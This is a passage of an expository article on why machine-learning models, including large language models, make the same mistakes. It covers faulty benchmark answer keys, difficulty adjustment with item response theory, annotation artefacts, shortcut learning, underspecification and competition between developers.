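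According to Stanford's *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are ambiguous, have a wrong answer key or have grading problems. After the researchers corrected these questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest in the ranking to second place.

These faults distort comparisons between strong models the most. Suppose 2% of a test's answer keys are wrong. For a model that knows 70% of the answers, the faulty keys cause less than 5% of its marked errors. For a model that knows 97%, they cause about 40%. Two strong models will usually give the same correct answer to a question with a faulty key, and a grader will record it as the same wrong answer. Some of the extra agreement among accurate models in the two 2025 studies could therefore come from faulty keys, although neither study gives a figure for this.

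Labelling mistakes don't explain all shared errors. One of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets consists of carefully selected statements with almost no such mistakes, but errors on it were still correlated across models, at 0.28 for the models' answers and 0.36 for mass-mean probes.

### Which results survive the audit

Chen's mathematical results, including the co-failure cap, don't depend on any test data. His comparison of three-model votes with the best model in each group is also fairly reliable for the hard multiple-choice test, because grading it only requires matching a letter.

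Chen had also trained a router to choose a model for each question and found almost no gain over always using the best one. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) later found similar limits when it compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Many reached about the same accuracy, far below that of an oracle. More training data, larger networks for reading the question and fuller training added an average of only 1.24 percentage points. The routers mostly learned which models were stronger in general and struggled to predict which would succeed on a particular hard question.

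Part of the gap between a router and an oracle may be impossible to close. Suppose random sampling gives each of two models an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. At least one of them solves it 75% of the time, so an oracle gains 25 points, but nobody can know beforehand which model to pick. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that this kind of chance reproduced much of the apparent gap among models given only light additional training with different seeds or data. Stronger training on different datasets produced real specialists, and routers could then gain something where the specialists' abilities clearly differed.

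*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that a failed router shows only that the clues and methods tried so far don't work, not that all routing must fail. *The Routing Plateau* suggests letting each model begin the task before choosing between them, since a question's wording may not reveal which model will have trouble with it.

After the audit, strong models rarely all fail on a well-posed question with a checkable answer. The main obstacle is identifying which model is right, especially when most of the others make the same mistake.

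### Hard questions or shared faults

Models can fail together on a question simply because it is hard. In the earlier example with 75 easier and 25 harder questions, networks erred independently on each question, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.57 across the whole test. Error consistency and CAPA would both count this correlation as excess overlap, because they calculate the overlap expected by chance as if every question were equally hard.

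Zinner (2026) reports in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* that question difficulty accounts for nearly all of the overlap in models' mistakes. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. This evidence is weak, partly because the two figures are different measures, so the drop between them doesn't show the effect of the adjustment alone. Also, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions, and the published data don't allow others to repeat the full analysis. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive overlap of 0.068 remained.

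Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, provide a stronger test, using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim, Garg and colleagues. They used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

pᵢⱼ = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ is how strongly success on the question depends on ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution again. The researchers fitted these numbers to the models' results and then looked at what the equation failed to predict. For example, if it gives a model a 90% chance of being right and the model is wrong, the unexplained part is −0.9. Two models have excess overlap if their unexplained parts tend to rise and fall together.

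When the equation treated all questions as equally hard, most models had strong excess overlap, as in the earlier studies. When it allowed difficulty to vary, the excess shrank sharply on both leaderboards, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

### Who decides what is hard?

This adjustment has a serious weakness because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own failures. Suppose five models have learned the same falsehood and all miss a question because of it. If the analysis includes only those five, the question looks very hard, and its difficulty seems to explain why they all failed. If the analysis also includes twenty models that haven't learned the falsehood, most of which answer correctly, the question looks easy, and its difficulty no longer seems to explain the five failures.

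Jo and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they fitted the equation to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have almost no excess overlap. As they added models from other developers, excess overlap appeared among the same OpenAI models, even though those models' answers had not changed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and could be expected to make similar errors. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, but their overlap appeared when the researchers added other kinds of models, including 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

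Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain any overlap in models' errors. In the extreme case, the account lists which models will answer each question correctly. It then predicts every result, so no overlap is left to count as shared error. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement to set aside, and a result near zero means little without that decision.

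Jo and colleagues reached different conclusions for the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and they concluded that there is some real excess overlap. On Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or are so alike that the method can't detect what they share.

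The relevant standard for brittleness is what a competent reader finds hard, and models can do badly on questions that people find easy. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models. Models tended to do worse on questions that people rated as harder, but the correlation was only −0.52.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs are an extreme case. If an analyst estimated difficulty from those runs alone, sentences with subject and object swapped would look very hard, even though people find them easy, and the runs' errors on them would look close to independent. Adjusting for difficulty this way would hide the failures that a test of brittleness is meant to detect.

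The adjustment also doesn't change the result of a vote. If 80% of models get a question wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong whether we attribute the error to a hard question or to a fault the models share. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A stronger model may help if the question requires more knowledge or reasoning, while adding a different kind of model to the ensemble may help if the fault is specific to one group of models.

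### Errors in the same direction

Numerical estimates show the direction of each error, which right-or-wrong scores don't. If a question were hard only because models lacked information, some might guess too high and others too low, and averaging their guesses would bring the estimate closer to the truth.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how often models make the same mistake, using 529 questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of +2 and one a hundred times too low has −2.

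Each model answered each question about 350 times. A model's answers to the same question varied independently, as expected from independent sampling, but this variation was small compared with the error they all shared. The shared error accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors across the test. By the formula for the effective number of members, 30 answers from one model are therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging up to 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

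Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the treatment of extreme values. Single answers from two different models had a correlation of about 0.59, so 30 such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

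Faulty answer keys explain little of the overlap in the models' mistakes. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having the wrong answer, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. The way people wrote the questions could still lead every model to the same mistakes, so this result doesn't show that the models alone are at fault.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But across 4,928 mixtures, Fortuna and Bertalanič found none that did significantly better than a team of copies of the best single model.

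## Where do the shared mistakes come from?

An ensemble can help locate the source of an error as well as correct it. If a vote among many runs of the same training procedure gets a question right, the runs that got it wrong did so because of chance differences between runs, such as their initial weights. If the vote is wrong too, something the runs have in common made the error likely. This could be the training data, the network's design, the way the training program adjusts the weights, or the question itself, which may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

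Researchers can narrow down the source of shared mistakes by changing what the members have in common. For example, an error that persists in an ensemble of different designs can't come from a feature of only one of them. But to identify a cause, researchers have to change only that factor and check whether the error goes away.

### Errors that depend on luck

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The runs averaged 94.42% on the test pictures, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points more than the worst. But runs that did well on some pictures had almost no advantage on others. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

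Within a run, errors on different pictures were almost independent. For example, about 36.2% of the runs got one picture right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

Jordan also draws on an earlier finding about these chances. Among pictures that 30 to 40% of runs label as cats, about 30 to 40% are cats. This property limits how many errors a vote can remove. Suppose that 90% of runs choose the same label on each of a group of examples with two possible labels, and that this majority label is right 90% of the time. A single run is wrong on 18% of these examples, because it can match the majority when the majority is wrong or differ from it when the majority is right. A very large vote always gives the majority label, so it is wrong on 10%. If the majority's share is q instead of 90%, a single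 run is wrong 2q(1 − q) of the time and the vote 1 − q, so the vote's error rate is 1/(2q) times the single run's. Since q is at most 1, the vote's error rate is at least half the single run's, however many members the ensemble has.

The same property implies that two runs disagree with each other about as often as a single run is wrong. Pairs of the 100 BERT runs disagreed less than half as often as a single run was wrong, so the runs shared even more of their mistakes than this property predicts.

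### Clues that annotators leave behind

Training data are the best-documented source of shared mistakes in natural language inference. To build the large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise sentence and asked them to write three others: one that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true, and one that must be false. Workers who write many such sentences fall into habits that reveal each sentence's label.

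In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. The premise is needed to judge whether the other sentence follows from it, so the classifier should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. It scored 67% on SNLI and 53% on MNLI, the dataset McCoy and colleagues later used to train their BERT runs. The workers who wrote the sentences had left clues to the labels, which researchers call annotation artefacts. They had often used words such as "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and had written sentences that followed from the premise by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

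Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models on SNLI. All three scored about 85% on the whole test but only about 70% on the examples that the premise-free classifier had got wrong. The models had different designs but had learned from the same sentences, so the data probably caused the drop. Sentences without telltale words may also be harder to judge, which could explain some of it.

In fact-checking, a network reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that classifiers given only part of this input also do better than always guessing the most common label.

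Training against a naive model, the method that Clark and colleagues used, tests the cause more directly. It keeps the network's design and the training sentences but reduces what the network can gain from using the artefact. The errors become less common, as they should if the artefact causes them. Xiong and colleagues showed that the correction works best when the naive model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a clue points to the right one of two answers 70% of the time, but the naive model puts this at 90%. On examples with no other evidence, the main network should learn to give each answer 50%. Instead it learns to give the clue's answer only 21%, because it offsets the naive model's overconfidence. Adjusting the naive model's probabilities before using them improved out-of-distribution accuracy in inference and fact-checking.

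These experiments show that annotation artefacts cause some of the errors shared by networks trained on these datasets. The experiments don't explain most errors of current large language models, which learn mainly from text not written as test material.

### The easiest rule that fits

The training data can't be the only cause of the shared mistakes. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen searched MNLI for examples in which the first sentence contains every word of the second, and found 2,158 where the second sentence follows from the first and 261 where it doesn't. The word-overlap shortcut is therefore right on 89% of these examples, and a network that had learned the relevant grammar would do better. BERT still learned the shortcut in every run.

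Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the other cause in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, shape and position each gave the right answer every time, so the network could have learned to use either. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, they found that it had learned to use position.

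They attribute such choices to the combination of the network's design, the data, the training objective and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A pattern that is easy for one kind of network to learn may be hard for another, or for a person. Most people would describe the pictures by shape without noticing the positions.

When the same rule is easiest for every member of an ensemble to learn, the members make the same mistakes. Word overlap seems to be such a rule, since even Sanh and colleagues' tiny BERT learned it. The role of easy patterns in large language models is mostly inferred from cases like these, because nobody can list all the rules that fit trillions of words of text.

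### What the training data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score the same on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In their experiments, image classifiers that differed only in random seed had almost equal accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs varied in the same way on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

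Underspecification explains why runs differ, but it doesn't by itself explain why they make the same mistakes. When the training data fit more than one rule, something else determines which rule a run learns. If it is the random seed, some runs will learn a better rule than others, and an ensemble may benefit. If every run is biased toward the same wrong rule, as with the stars and moons, they will all fail together. The BERT runs show both patterns. Their accuracy varied widely on sentences with subject and object swapped, but every run failed on nearly all the passive sentences.

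Jordan found that training runs also differ more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. He trained a classifier on ImageNet 1,000 times and estimated how much true accuracy varied between runs, excluding variation due to which pictures happened to be in the test. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. On the sketches, a typical group of 50 runs would include two whose true accuracy differed by more than a percentage point.

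On sketches, then, a run's errors are no longer independent, and a run that fails on one sketch is more likely to fail on others. We would expect this if each run had settled on one of several rules that work equally well on photographs. Jordan doesn't test that explanation and describes the cause as unknown.

Large differences between runs can also come simply from unstable training, in which some runs go badly. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. He attributes the larger figure to this instability.

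### Changing one ingredient at a time

Researchers can separate the causes by training pairs of networks that differ in one respect and counting the mistakes they share. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk came close to this with image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021). Some of their pairs differed only in random seed, and others in training settings, design, training method or dataset. The more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. A different method or dataset reduced the overlap more than a different design did. Two models that each scored about 76.5% on ImageNet reached 83.4% when combined, an unusually large gain for an ensemble of two.

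This is strong evidence that the way people train networks causes much of the overlap in their mistakes, at least for images. It doesn't fully separate the effects of data and training method, because models trained on different datasets often differed in method too.

One of Jordan's experiments isolates the effect of having too little data. He weakened his CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways. In one version he removed 80% of the training pictures, the same ones for every run. In the other he kept all the pictures but stopped flipping and shifting them at random during training, a technique called data augmentation. Single networks of both kinds scored about 87.5%, but large ensembles of them did not score the same:

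| What was missing | One network | Large ensemble | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the pictures | 87.5% | 91.2% | 70% |
| 80% of the pictures | 87.5% | 89.8% | 82% |

The networks were equally accurate, but those trained on fewer pictures shared more of their mistakes. Changing the random seed cannot replace the information in the missing pictures.

Yuan and colleagues also varied one feature of the networks at a time, using text classifiers. Attacks transferred least between networks that used different tokens, and next least between networks with different designs. Doing this with large language models would mean training many of them from scratch, so researchers mostly compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were only modestly less correlated between models from different families than between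 models from the same family, so most of the correlation came from something other than a shared family.

Their results also indicate that the overlap is already present in what the models compute before they answer, so it isn't just a shared habit of answering "yes". At matched rates of accepting claims, the models' errors correlated at 0.25 when the researchers used written answers and at 0.28 when they used probes to read the models' internal activations.

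### Shared tokens, objectives and outputs

Tokenization is known to cause some errors, such as those on styled characters, but it can't explain why models with different vocabularies make the same false claim.

The shared mistakes might come from the training objective. Language models first learn to predict the next token, and the loss is lowest when their probabilities match how often each token follows in the training text. If 80% of the texts that name a capital for Pennsylvania wrongly said Philadelphia, the best possible predictor would give Philadelphia a probability of 80%, whatever its design. As models got better at predicting the same text, their errors would therefore become more alike. This could help explain why more accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answers, and it fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that the larger of their small models grew more similar late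 in training.

This explanation is still an inference, because developers train models further after this stage, partly to make their answers more accurate, and nobody has measured how much of the original tendency towards common beliefs remains. A question with a tempting wrong answer can also lead models to the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the wrong option that most failing models chose was often an attractive one. However, models also share wrong answers when they have no options to choose from. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed the same problem from the MATH set, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

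Models can also inherit mistakes from each other. Distillation can pass on a teacher's errors along with its correct answers, because the student is trained to match both. Developers may include text written by other companies' models in their training data, on purpose or by accident. That would explain near-duplicates such as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, which chose the same wrong option almost every time. The mechanism is well established, but how much it contributes to the mistakes commercial models share is unknown, because developers seldom disclose all their training data.

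### Choosing a letter after random characters

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for agreement that couldn't come from shared knowledge. They generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters, showed each string to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet several pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The pattern was similar with and without random sampling. The researchers concluded that the models share built-in tendencies, or inductive biases.

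A fixed preference for certain letters can't explain the result, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ. This has the same form as the error-consistency formula and calculates the expected agreement from how often each model chooses each letter. Suppose two models ignore the string and each choose A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each. They will agree on 52% of strings, about twice as often as if they guessed evenly, but the expected agreement is also 52%, so κ is 0.

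Models could share mistakes because the letter they prefer depends on the string. A model with no basis for choosing a letter might pick one it has just seen. If the strings use the 94 visible characters on an English keyboard, about 75% of them contain a capital A, B, C or D, and about 42% contain exactly one of these letters. Suppose two models both copy that one letter on the same 35% of all strings and otherwise choose evenly at random. They would agree on 51% of strings, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and κ would be 0.35, as high as the strongest correlation in the experiment. Lower-case letters might have an effect too. The paper's example string contains no a, b or c in upper or lower case, but it has three d's.

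Testing the models on strings without these letters would check this explanation. If the models no longer agreed, their original agreement would have come from a habit of copying, a much narrower shared tendency than the researchers suggest. Even if they still agreed, they could have learned the tendency from similar training data. The experiment rules out knowledge of the right answer as the cause of this agreement, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the models' design.

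### Similar writing and similar mistakes

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that write in similar ways also make the same mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar any two answers were with a program that compresses text. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

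[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they had more patterns in common and compressed to 550 bytes together, it would be 0.3. The researchers then shuffled the characters of each answer and measured again, which let them remove the part of the distance that comes only from the answers' length and mix of characters.

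They compared the remaining distance with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of questions. They corrected for wrong answers that the other models also gave, and controlled for the two models' accuracy and for how similar their open-ended answers were in meaning. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers (average correlation −0.216, 95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122).

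A correlation of that size accounts for less than 5% of the variation in how pairs rank. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but on six the interval included zero. With a better measure of similarity in meaning, it shrank to −0.106 (interval −0.199 to −0.013). It also weakened with two common compression programs that capture less of a text's structure.

Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models that wrote differently from one another and compared them with equally accurate groups. When all five models were wrong, the varied groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often. The difference was −0.040 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but its interval, from −0.092 to 0.011, includes zero. The benefit was clearer in majority votes, where the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 12.7. The interval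 for that difference excluded zero.

The study shows that a similarity between models can help predict their shared mistakes even when it is unrelated to the test questions, but it doesn't show what makes the models similar. The researchers' stated intuition is that developers have converged on similar data, designs and training methods, and perhaps train models on one another's outputs. Their experiment didn't vary any of these factors.

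### Can competition alone explain the overlap?

Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how developers build their models. In finance, the efficient market hypothesis implies that easy profits don't last, because traders who notice them soon compete them away. Roth argues similarly that if people could easily combine cheap models into something much better than any single model at the same price, someone would already be selling the combination. He therefore assumes that at any given time, simple combinations do little better than the best single model available for the same money, and works out what this implies about the models' errors.

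Suppose the same budget buys either one answer from a model that is 90% accurate or one answer from each of three cheaper models that are 88% accurate. If the cheaper models erred independently on two-choice questions, their majority vote would be 96% accurate, and nobody would have a reason to buy the expensive model. The vote is no better than 90% accurate only if at least two of the three models are wrong on at least 10% of the questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Roth proves that if no such bargains exist, the mistakes of models that a buyer could afford to combine must be concentrated on a small share of questions, many of them hard for all the models.

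The conclusion is stronger if a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer whenever at least one of the models gives it. If the three models combined with this checker still score no higher than 90%, all three must fail together on at least 10% of questions. Each model fails on only 12%, so at least five sixths of its mistakes must be on questions that the other two also get wrong.

If one model were much better than the rest at an easily recognised kind of question, such as tax law, a router could send that model all the tax questions and outperform every individual model. Routers do not achieve such gains, so no model has a large advantage over the rest on a common, easily recognised kind of question.

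Roth tested these predictions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using the commercial models available in successive quarters. Combining models helped little compared with using a single model, errors were strongly concentrated on certain questions, and few models had particular strengths. Mistakes in the test's answer key could explain some of the concentration.

This argument explains why large, easily exploited differences between models should be rare, but not why two models give the same wrong answer. Competition could remove a bargain without changing any model's mistakes, for example if sellers raised the prices of cheap models that work well together. It could also lead developers to copy one another's data and methods, which would then be the direct causes of the shared mistakes.

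The argument is also weaker where answers are hard to check. On the Colombian law questions, an oracle that picked the best answer from among the models would have done clearly better than the best single model. A cheap and reliable checker could close enough of that gap to make a much better product, but without one the gap can persist in a competitive market.

Competition doesn't always make models alike, either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a model in which developers divide their spending between several abilities and care about how they compare with their rivals. If spending improves every developer's models in the same way, the models end up with similar strengths. If some developers can improve certain abilities more cheaply than their rivals, they may stay different or even specialise. On real leaderboards, more and more developers have come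 close to the best scores, but their models' relative strengths have continued to differ. The comparison covers broad categories of ability, so two models with the same balance of strengths could still fail on different questions.
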